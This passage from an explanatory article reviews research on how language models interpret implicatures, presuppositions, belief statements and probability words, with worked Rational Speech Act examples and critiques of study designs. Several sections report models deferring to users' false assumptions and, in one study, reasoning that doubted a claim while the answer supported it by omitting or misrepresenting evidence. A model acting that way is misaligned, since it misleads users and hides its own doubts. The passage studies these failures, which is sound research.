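The gap between 60 and 89 percent overstates how often models misread such questions. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed on them. On the full set of 819, GPT-4o scored 82 percent. Selection also raised the human figure. The researchers kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so those annotators had to match the consensus at least 80 percent of the time on average, however ambiguous the original pool was.

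GPT-4o had also written the situations and the intended interpretations. The annotators' consensus matched GPT-4o's intended interpretation 27 percent of the time in the hard baseline subset and 94 percent of the time on the remaining items. The hard items are useful for studying how models and people differ, but not for estimating how often they do.

The smaller models did better when prompts discouraged strong or uncharitable conclusions, or spelled out the steps of a cooperative listener's reasoning. GPT-5-nano's score rose from 41 to 73 percent on the full set, while the larger models' scores barely changed. Whether a model infers too little or too much seems to depend heavily on the task. De Santis and colleagues told models to look for unsupported inferences, and the models rejected many that people accept. Arai and Ren gave models situations full of cues and asked what the speaker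 was implying, and the models sometimes found an implication that people did not.

### Unusual wording and the question before it

Even the preceding question can change what a reply implies. If Jeanne says "Toby's house is tiny, right?" and Manu replies "It's small", he suggests that it isn't tiny. If she had only asked whether he had been to Toby's house, the same reply would suggest this less strongly. Ginige Batlle and Rohde (2026), in *Expectations in implicatures*, compared 35 people with 59 runs of ChatGPT 5.2 on pairs of exchanges like these. They also tested *manner implicatures*, which arise from unusual wording. In one example, a character says it looks as if someone went to John's head "with electric-powered cutting implements", which suggests that the haircut is bad.

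Both people and ChatGPT drew more implicatures when the question had raised the relevant alternative. The question had a similar effect on both kinds of implicature in people, but in ChatGPT it had a large effect on manner implicatures and a small one on scalar implicatures. This fits the idea that the model has learned a fairly fixed interpretation of words like "small" and relies more on context when the wording is unfamiliar. The study provides little evidence about which kind of implicature is easier, because a "yes" answer counted as drawing a manner implicature and a "no" answer as drawing a scalar one.

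Manner implicatures also produced the least agreement among people in Kang's study. For roundabout descriptions of causes, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims" instead of "The intruders killed the victims," people chose the expected interpretation 79 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for sarcasm.

Across all types of implicature, Gemini-flash-1.5 chose the intended interpretation for every literal item but only two-thirds of the implied ones. People did almost as well on implied meanings (90 percent) as on literal ones (94 percent). Results on items about numbers differed greatly by scoring method, which Kang changed along with the models. People normally take "I'm taking five courses" to mean exactly five. Both models that answered a prompt got all six such items right, while GPT-Neo, scored by the probability it assigned to each interpretation,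 got one.

### A kettle for $10,000

Numbers can also mean something quite different from what they state. If a friend says "This coffee cost me a million dollars!", people conclude that the coffee was overpriced and that it did not cost a million dollars. The *Rational Speech Act* framework is a mathematical model of how listeners reach such conclusions. It describes a listener who asks why a speaker would have chosen these words, and it has three parts:

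$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m)\,P(m)$$

$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\log L_0(m \mid u) - C(u)\big)$$

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The *literal listener* $L_0$ starts from the prior probability $P(m)$ of each possible meaning $m$ and rules out meanings that make the utterance $u$ false. The function $[\![u]\!](m)$ is 1 if $u$ is literally true when $m$ holds, and 0 otherwise. The *speaker* $S_1$ prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to the right meaning and have a low cost $C(u)$, for example because they are short. The *pragmatic listener* $L_1$ infers from the utterance what such a speaker probably meant.

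Take the software engineer who writes that some of the tests passed. Suppose she knows the results, could as easily have written "all", and the colleague thinks it equally likely that all the tests passed or only some did. "Some passed" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "All passed" leaves only one possibility. If all the tests passed, the speaker weighs "all", which gives the truth a probability of 1, against "some", which gives it 1/2. She therefore writes "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some passed, she always writes "some". The pragmatic listener who reads "some" concludes that not all the tests passed with probability

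$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac34.$$

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the colleague had been 90 percent sure that all the tests would pass, the same calculation would give only 0.19.

These equations cannot yet handle exaggeration, because the speaker never says anything false. Kao and colleagues (2014) solved this by adding the speaker's feeling $a$ about the price $s$, and a goal $g$, which may be to convey the price, the feeling or both:

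$$L_1(s,a \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(a \mid s) \sum_g P(g)\,S_1(u \mid s,a,g).$$

A speaker who wants to convey a feeling doesn't mind if the literal listener gets the price wrong. Suppose a kettle costs $50 with probability 0.999 and $10,000 otherwise. One buyer in ten finds a $50 kettle expensive, and everyone finds a $10,000 kettle expensive. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the speaker has only two possible goals, to convey the price or to convey his feeling, that both are equally likely, and that saying either price takes no effort.

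A literal listener who hears "It cost $10,000" is certain that the buyer is annoyed, while one who hears "$50" thinks so with probability 0.1. An annoyed buyer of a $50 kettle who wants to convey the annoyance therefore says "$10,000" with probability 1/1.1, or 0.91. This explanation has a weight of 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.91, or about 0.091. If the kettle really cost $10,000, the buyer would say so with probability 1 to convey the price and 0.91 to convey annoyance. That explanation has a weight of 0.001 × 1.91, or about 0.002. The pragmatic listener is thus 98 percent sure that the kettle cost $50 and that the buyer thought it expensive.

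*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes the same reasoning for the million-dollar coffee and how it extends to irony. If someone in California calls the weather terrible, a listener who knows the weather there is rarely terrible can infer that the speaker is delighted with it.

The framework lets researchers test the parts of an interpretation separately. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using Kao and colleagues' scenarios about kettles, watches and laptops. The models first estimated how likely people were to pay various prices, and how likely a buyer was to find each price expensive. Their estimates correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 on the first question and 0.78 to 0.97 on the second.

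When the models judged what an item actually cost from the price a speaker stated, the correlations between their judgments and people's fell to between 0.37 and 0.53. The models mostly took the stated price too literally. People also tend to interpret "$50" as roughly $50 and "$48" as exactly $48, but the models treated the round numbers as the more exact ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then put each model's estimates of prices and feelings into the equations, and the results correlated with human interpretations at more than 0.9. The models' estimates were therefore good enough to produce human-like interpretations, but the models did not combine them as people do. The correlation is slightly inflated because the researchers tuned two parameters for each model to the human data. The low correlations in the direct test may also partly reflect how the models use a probability scale, since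 Gemini often gave answers near 0 or 1.

When the prompt included a worked example about a toaster, with reasoning modelled on the equations, the models' interpretations became more human-like and the correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.60. A simpler example, which only pointed out that toasters normally cost about $50, worked better, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.77. Directing the models to knowledge they already had apparently helped. All three models date from 2024, and in the direct test they gave a number without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for current models that reason before they answer.

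### Tests on which models match or beat people

Other studies found that models did as well as people or better. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024), GPT-4 picked the right meaning for 94.0 percent of lines from a Chinese sitcom, and people picked it for 93.1 percent of a sample of 32 lines. *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?* (Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa, 2023) tested five models and 147 people on dialogues based on Grice's principles, and GPT-4 outscored every person. GPT-4 scored 4.80 and the best person 4.55, according to the abstract of the 2025 version, which appears in Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs* (2025). A group of mostly Serbian students averaged 2.80, and native English speakers in the United States averaged 2.34.

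The low human averages are a reason for caution, because they may partly reflect something other than comprehension, such as effort or skill at answering test questions. People recognised between 78 and 100 percent of the implicatures in ImplicatureX, and it would be strange if ordinary readers did so much worse with Gricean dialogues. *When AI Reads Between the Lines*, an article by the same researchers, also acknowledges that their test left out tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures. Transcripts of telephone calls omit these too, which may be one reason people did worst on the natural conversations in ImplicatureX.

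The items also differ. In the sitcom test, a model only has to choose the implied meaning over the literal one and some distractors. In DRInQ, every wrong option is what the question would mean in another situation, and models do much worse. Scripted lines also tend to have a clear point, which real callers' remarks often lack.

Open-ended questions give a model no answer options to help it. In nine such questions in *How does GPT-4.1 comprehend conversational implicatures*, GPT-4.1 recovered the meanings that linguistic theory predicts, mainly by contrasting the speaker's words with alternatives. This shows that the model can draw such inferences, but nine questions are too few to show how reliably it does so.

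*Implicature in Interaction* reports the closest match between models and the spread of human answers. Hota and Jokinen had 51 people and five models sort 30 messages to a chatbot by whether the writer was seeking information, seeking guidance or expressing a feeling. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22 and GPT-3.5 on only 10. But GPT-4 tracked the split in people's answers more closely than GPT-4o did. Its scores accounted for 97 percent of the variation between messages in how many people chose "expressing a feeling", and for 89 and 71 percent in the other two categories.

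A test with only three broad categories can detect few of the errors that the harder tests expose. A model can recognise that "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a request for guidance without working out what kind of help the writer wants. With such coarse labels, it would also be hard to distinguish the offer to carry a sibling's shopping from the insult that a model mistook it for.

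## Do models notice what a sentence takes for granted?

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses an example to show why hearers need to notice presuppositions. Peter thinks that France has a king, and asks Mary how old the king of France is. He doesn't say that France has a king, but takes it for granted by using the word "the". Mary knows there is no king. She can tell Peter so, or she can guess "65" and leave him believing that she thinks there is a king too.

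"The" is a trigger, like "stop" in the engineer's message. So is "again", which presupposes that something has happened before. "Know", "realised" and "resent" presuppose that what follows them is true, and linguists call such verbs *factive*. Presuppositions survive negation, questions and "if". Linguists call this *projection*. For example, "Did Dana realise that the tests had failed?" still conveys that the tests failed.

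A colleague who hadn't heard about the failure would probably accept that it happened and answer the question. This silent acceptance is called *accommodation*, and it depends on plausibility. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a speaker whose pets we know nothing about. We readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet", but are less likely to accept "I have to take my penguin to the vet".

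### False assumptions about politicians

Sieker and colleagues asked three models 1,104 questions in German, each of which took for granted that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The questions combined 23 triggers, three sentence forms (a plain question, a negated one and one with "possibly"), likely and unlikely activities, and eight pairings of parties. Each model answered every question three times, and annotators judged whether it had corrected the false assumption.

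| | Corrected | Accepted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

The type of trigger made little consistent difference. GPT-4o corrected 90 percent of the assumptions that came with verbs like "stop" and 74 percent of those that came with possessives, but trigger type had no significant effect after controlling for the other factors. Sentence form didn't affect GPT-4o either, though it did affect Llama.

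The plausibility of the assumption mattered more. GPT-4o corrected 94 percent of assumptions about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, and 74 percent of those about ordinary ones, such as giving a speech. It also corrected 91 percent when the questions paired the AfD with the Left party, but 70 percent when they paired the Left with the centre-left SPD. People also accommodate plausible assumptions more readily. But a model could get these results by reacting to any improbable event in a prompt, so a high correction rate is weak evidence that it handles triggers well.

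### Missing the trigger, lacking the fact, or deferring

A model that accepts a false assumption may have missed the word or phrase that signals it. It may also lack the information to identify the assumption as false, or it may have detected the error but still answered in line with the user's assumption.

Researchers can test for missed triggers with sentences that require no knowledge of the facts. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" implies that something hit a light post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested such pairs, along with other simple inferences, in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The majority answer of three people was correct on 98 percent of a sample of items. GPT-3.5 tended to accept the inference with both kinds of verb. GPT-4 did better but still fell short of people.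 These models are more than three years old, and current ones may not make the same errors.

To find out whether a model lacks the fact, researchers can ask about it directly. Lachenmaier and colleagues did this with the positions that four German parties took before the 2024 European elections. They asked three times whether a party held its actual position and three times whether it held the opposite one. Then they asked loaded questions. The AfD favours permanent border controls, for example, but they asked whether voters resented the fact that it did not.

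GPT-4o corrected only 38 percent of the false assumptions, a far smaller share than in the study of party conferences. Ignorance explains some of these failures. When GPT-4o had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false assumption all three times in 85 percent of cases. But even when it had answered all six correctly, it corrected the assumption all three times in only 53 percent of cases.

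In the remaining failures, models could be missing the trigger or deferring to the user. Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that models imitate the way people avoid contradicting each other. GPT-4o answered 90 percent of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 64 percent when it was "no", so it leaned towards agreement even without a trigger.

A better test of deference keeps the claim the same and varies who makes it or why. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) does this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users either asked whether a false statement was true or mentioned the same statement while asking for study resources or academic papers. Because the users stated the falsehoods outright, missed presupposition triggers can't explain the results. The models objected in 65 percent of their replies to requests for material, and most models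 objected less often to these requests than when asked to check the statement.

The models also objected less when users attributed the statement to a textbook than when they attributed it to a friend. This could be deference, or it could be a reasonable response to uncertainty, since a textbook is better evidence than a friend and a reader who is unsure of the facts should give it more weight. The evidence for deference would be clearest if a model was certain of the fact, could identify what the sentence assumes, and still corrected a professor less often than a student. None of these studies checks all three conditions on the same items.

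Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims overall, and 37 to 70 percent when the user demanded an article.

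The researchers read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. The reasoning text expressed doubt in 57 percent of them, and in 43 percent it left out or misrepresented evidence. This suggests that the models sometimes detected a problem but supported the claim anyway. However, a user who demands a supporting article is explicitly asking the model to go along with the claim, so those prompts partly measure obedience.

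### Medical questions and the cost of correcting too much

In one question from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user's 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have told her that she will get no treatment because of this, and the user asks what to expect. A reply that only describes palliative care leaves a dangerous error uncorrected, because even advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable.

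Zhu and colleagues put 585 questions containing false assumptions to seven models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, fully correcting the false assumption in 27 percent of the questions, while GPT-4o did so in 6 percent. These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail with ordinary patients, because the researchers had mostly kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already failed.

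Telling a model to look for false assumptions raises its score on tests like this one. But Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that it also makes models reject true assumptions. They gave Gemini 3 Flash individual assumptions from the *Cancer-Myth* questions to check. Without outside documents, it identified 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web search didn't help with the true ones. On simpler factual questions, Gemini with web search identified 94 percent of the false assumptions and accepted a much larger share of the true ones, 76 percent.

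A test that contains only false assumptions therefore can't distinguish a well-informed model from one that objects to almost everything. Most real questions don't contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues found one in about 13 percent of 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. They used this share to weight a model's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for questions with false assumptions ($V_F$) and for ordinary questions ($V_T$):

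$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T.$$

A method that raises $V_F$ by one point is worth using only if it lowers $V_T$ by less than 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15 points. By this standard, simply asking the model the question worked best. But the formula counts an unnecessary correction and an accepted false belief as equally bad, and for a cancer patient the second could be far worse. Patients may also make false assumptions more often than chatbot users in general.

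People might not do better on these questions. Sieker and colleagues expected people to reject the blatant falsehoods they used, but they note that no comprehensive study has examined how people reply to false presuppositions. They also cite experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and less carefully.

People can miss errors even when a model's reply points them out. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 people rated false academic statements before and after reading a model's reply. After an explicit refutation, English speakers marked the statement as inaccurate in only 47 percent of their ratings. After an indirect objection, they did so in 29 percent. Replies to requests for material averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

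### Knowing and believing

Unlike "know", "believe" doesn't presuppose that what follows is true. If a user says "I believe that humans only use 10 percent of their brains", we learn what the user thinks, whether or not it's true. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou describes asking ChatGPT what fraction of the brain he believes people use. Instead of answering, the model explains that the 10 percent figure is a myth.

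Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, including Zou, introduced a test of this behaviour in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is "yes" even if X is false. The team's 2025 study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", accuracy was only 1.6 percent lower for false beliefs. Misunderstanding the verb "believe" therefore can't explain most of the problem.

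Nguyen and Salim (2026) argue in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that models judge whether a claim is true instead of answering the question the user asked. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

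Models answered correctly for 25 percent of false claims when they checked the claim in their reasoning, and for 76 percent when they didn't. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". The models could mostly tell what the user believed, but tended to correct the user instead of saying so.

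This is the reverse of accommodation, since the model corrects a claim it only had to report. But the test question is also strange, because people rarely need to ask what they have just said they believe. A cooperative reader might assume the user wants to know whether the belief is right. Nguyen and Salim didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know how many would respond as the model did.

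### The proviso problem

Conditionals make it possible to test what a reader takes a sentence to assume without asking the reader to correct anybody. Consider this sentence:

> If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up.

Call the first part $A$ and the second part $B$. The words "his sister" make $B$ presuppose $p$, that John has a sister. People who hear the whole sentence normally conclude that he has one. Influential accounts called *satisfaction theories* predict a weaker conclusion.

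In these theories, a presupposition has to hold at the point where the hearer interprets its trigger. Let $c$ be the set of possibilities that the speakers haven't ruled out. On hearing "if John flies to London", the hearer temporarily sets aside every possibility in which he doesn't fly. The second part then requires John to have a sister in all the possibilities that are left:

$$c \cap A \subseteq p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c \subseteq (A \to p).$$

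Here $A$ and $p$ stand for the possibilities in which each statement is true, and $A \to p$ for those in which $A$ is false or $p$ is true. John may or may not fly to London and may or may not have a sister, which gives four possibilities. The theory rules out only the one in which he flies and has no sister. He could still stay at home and have no sister, because the hearer had set that possibility aside. The theory therefore predicts the presupposition "if John flies to London, he has a sister". The mismatch between this and what people conclude is the *proviso problem*.

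The weaker conclusion is sometimes reasonable. From "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", a hearer may infer only that John has a wetsuit if he dives. One explanation is that hearers compare how likely $p$ is in general, $\Pr(p \mid c)$, with how likely it is if $A$ is true, $\Pr(p \mid A, c)$. Diving makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, so the conditional makes sense by itself. Flying to London doesn't make having a sister any more likely. A speaker who takes for granted that John has a sister if he flies to London probably does so because she thinks he has a sister, so the hearer concludes that he does.

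*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 people with four models on 90 sentences of this kind. The first part of each sentence was relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant to the presupposition. People and models assumed the speaker was honest and reliable, and rated from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true. Some saw only the sentences, and others also saw a line of background, such as where the person was from.

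People gave lower ratings when the first part of a sentence was irrelevant. GPT-5 did the opposite, averaging 5.8 for relevant sentences and 6.5 for irrelevant ones when there was no background. It gave a 6 to both Jack's wetsuit in "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" and Sara's in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". Azin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 relied on the possessive and ignored relevance.

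Yet the explanation based on probabilities also predicts that hearers will infer the presupposition outright when the first part is irrelevant. GPT-5's ratings fit this prediction better than people's do. People may have doubted that Sara owns a wetsuit because few people do, or because the sentence is odd. When the first part was irrelevant, their ratings closely followed how likely the presupposition was in general.

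Across sentences, the small Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated best with people's, at 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's in either condition. The ranking was nearly reversed for the models' explanations. Claude Haiku 4 scored the explanations against a checklist based on linguistic theory, and in the version with background, GPT-5 met 63 percent of the criteria and Qwen 39 percent. On the criteria for consistency between an explanation and the model's own rating, GPT-5 scored 75 percent and Qwen 59 percent.

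Azin and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have matched people through word associations without reasoning as people do. Qwen may also just be worse at writing explanations. The checklist draws on satisfaction theories, so it could penalise an explanation that accurately describes how people reach their judgements. Two linguistics students who checked a sample of the scores agreed with Claude's verdicts 79 percent of the time and with each other 89 percent of the time.

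## Do "likely" and "possible" mean the same to models as to people?

When the engineer writes that it's "probably fine" to stop checking the logs, her colleague has to judge how sure she is. Researchers have studied such judgements since the 1960s, when Sherman Kent of the Central Intelligence Agency surveyed people about the phrases that intelligence reports use for uncertainty. Researchers usually ask people what percentage a phrase stands for.

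### What people mean by these words

On average, people's ratings of probability phrases follow the expected order. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings each. "Very likely" averages 85 percent, "likely" 66 and "unlikely" 20. A review of health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found nearly the same average for "very likely", 84 percent.

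Individuals differ far more than these averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* points out that one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States to give a percentage for each of 14 expressions of uncertainty, in steps of five. On average, two randomly chosen people gave the same number only 18 percent of the time.

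What people mean by "likely" also depends on the event. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less. One called an avalanche "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would release one. A forecaster may consider even a 10 percent chance high when the event is an avalanche.

People disagree most about "possible". The statisticians Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies and found that people's answers fell into two groups, one near zero and one near 50 percent. The average was about 37 percent, which describes neither group. It is what you would get if about three-quarters of people had answered 50 and the rest 0. Duan and colleagues' table gives 46 percent for "possible", so the size of any gap between models and people depends on which compilation the human figure comes from.

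### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

If a model tells a doctor that a side effect is "unlikely", we could measure what probability the model assigns to "unlikely" when it reads the word in someone else's text, how often the things it calls unlikely happen, or what probability the doctor takes from the answer. A model could read other people's "unlikely" as 20 percent, as people do, and still use the word for side effects that half of patients get.

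Even researchers move too quickly from how models read "likely" to how they use it. Kejriwal (2026), in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, says that a model might use "likely" for an 80 percent probability while a human reader assumes 65 percent. But the comparison with people behind this example had models put numbers on words, which measures how they read "likely". The claims a model itself calls "likely" could come true more or less than 80 percent of the time.

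### How models read the words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. Each model rated each expression ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

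The models rated the words in between as more probable than people do. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models, compared with the human figure of 37 from Mosteller and Youtz. But many people put "possible" near 50, so the models may have learned one of the two common human readings. The gap would be only about five points if measured against the 46 in Duan and colleagues' table.

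The other gaps were small compared with the disagreement among people. People's average ratings for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100, and the models' add up to about 96, a combined difference of about 11 points. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the combined difference was only about three points. The human figures also come from studies much older than the models, so usage may have changed.

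The models inflated negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive words, but only by about two points. The study's abstract emphasizes the negative words, though Petridis and colleagues call the difference suggestive rather than established.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but didn't bring them closer to people's. It also introduced some strange errors. GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1 percent because it had estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing. For "possible", explanations made some of the strongest models less consistent, perhaps because the explanations considered more than one meaning of the word.

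The researchers then asked models to turn a number into a word and, in a separate conversation, to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25, the expected error from always answering 50.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain" and "about even". These figures come from the preprint. Kejriwal's article describes the same study, which appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably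 Isn't Enough*.

Changing the language of the prompt sometimes shifted a model's estimates by more than the difference between models and people. GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, which may reflect the translation as well as the model. The article reports that changing "he" to "she" often made models' estimates more rigid. The preprint gives little support for this, because it found almost no significant differences between prompts about men and women.

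### When the model has its own opinion

These tests mostly use statements that a model can't check against its own knowledge. In real text, the reader may already have a view about the claim being hedged. Belem and colleagues studied this in 2024 by asking how likely a speaker thought a statement was. Some statements were impossible to check, as in "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Others were trivia that most people would know to be true or false, such as a claim about which city is the capital of Peru.

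On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models matched people's answers better than individual people matched each other, partly because the models repeatedly gave the most common human answer. On the trivia, however, the models confused what the speaker thought with what was true. The six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, even though the speaker had used the same words. The difference was much smaller for people.

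The effect was largest for "possible", with a gap of 49.5 points between true and false statements, compared with 5.7 for "uncertain". Some gap is reasonable. "Possible" leaves the speaker's confidence unclear, and the truth of the statement is weak evidence of that confidence, since people are more often confident of true things than of false ones. But human readers had the same evidence and relied on it much less than the models did.

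Belem and colleagues found the same pattern with 400 more statements, and also when they sampled answers instead of taking the most probable one. The models they tested are now old. Petridis and colleagues tested newer ones but gave them words without statements, so their results can't show whether the problem has gone away. The closest recent evidence is Nguyen and Salim's finding that open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families often judged a claim when they only had to report a user's belief about it.

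### How often models are right when they hedge

Duan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, wanted to learn from a model's own answers how much confidence each of its phrases deserves. Their method, VOCAL, gives every phrase $i$ a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1. An answer's score $c_y$ is the average over the phrases it contains. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, VOCAL chooses the scores that minimise

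$$\mathbb{E}\big[-z\log c_y-(1-z)\log(1-c_y)\big]+\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2.$$

The first part penalises high scores for wrong answers and low scores for right ones. Suppose "I think" has a score of 0.7 and "likely" has 0.5. An answer that contains both phrases gets a score of 0.6. The penalty is then $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ if the answer is right and $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ if it is wrong.

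When every answer contains just one phrase, the best score for "likely" is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers that contain it and $k$ is the number of those that are right. If 13 out of 20 are right, "likely" gets 0.65. If it appears in only two answers and both are wrong, it gets 0.

The second part is meant to protect rare phrases from such extremes by pulling the scores of similar phrases together. $W_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two phrases, and $\gamma$, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the pull. But the default similarity measure counts shared three-unit sequences, presumably of letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" share most of their letters, so the method would treat them as similar even though they have opposite meanings.

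The table shows some of the published scores next to the human averages.

| | People | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo, science questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.880 | – |
| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | – | – |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | – | 0.997 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.908 |
| "Not completely confident" | – | – | 0.760 | 0.003 |

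The low scores for "likely" and "very likely" can't support Duan and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o uses these phrases very differently from people. The method would produce a score of exactly 0 for a phrase that appeared in only a couple of answers, all wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often each phrase appeared. "Very likely" also shares its score of 0.355 with seven other phrases, including "because" and "can", which would be a strange coincidence if each score were based on many answers.

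Another oddity is that all of GPT-4o's scores are multiples of 1/31, to within rounding, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on science questions are multiples of 1/25. Minimising the formula above wouldn't normally produce such regular steps, so the published scores may have gone through some further conversion. In that case, a 0 might only mean that "likely" came last.

Results for whole answers are more informative than scores for single phrases. One measure is how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, this happened only 41 percent of the time when the scores came from the human table, which is worse than guessing, and about 60 percent of the time with VOCAL. VOCAL's best published result was about 72 percent, so the phrases contain some information about which answers are right. However, the prompt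 told the models to use uncertainty phrases and gave them a list, so they may hedge differently without those instructions.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether a model's hedges consistently reflect its own confidence. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences containing "I think" to get the confidence that "I think" stands for in that model. This method measures how stable an answer is rather than how often it's right, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

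Researchers tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Within one set, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence behind new uses of that hedge to within 8 to 16 percentage points. When they applied the averages to a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points.

For most of these models, whether they hedged at all was more informative than which hedge they chose. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, largely because sentences with no hedge came out as the most confident. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

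Liu and Cohan conclude that models don't apply their own scale consistently. But they didn't compare the models with people, who also adjust their words to the subject, as the avalanche forecasters did. A reader who knows the subject can allow for this, but someone who asks the same chatbot medical and legal questions can't easily tell how much the meaning of "probably" has shifted between them.

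### How people read a model's hedges

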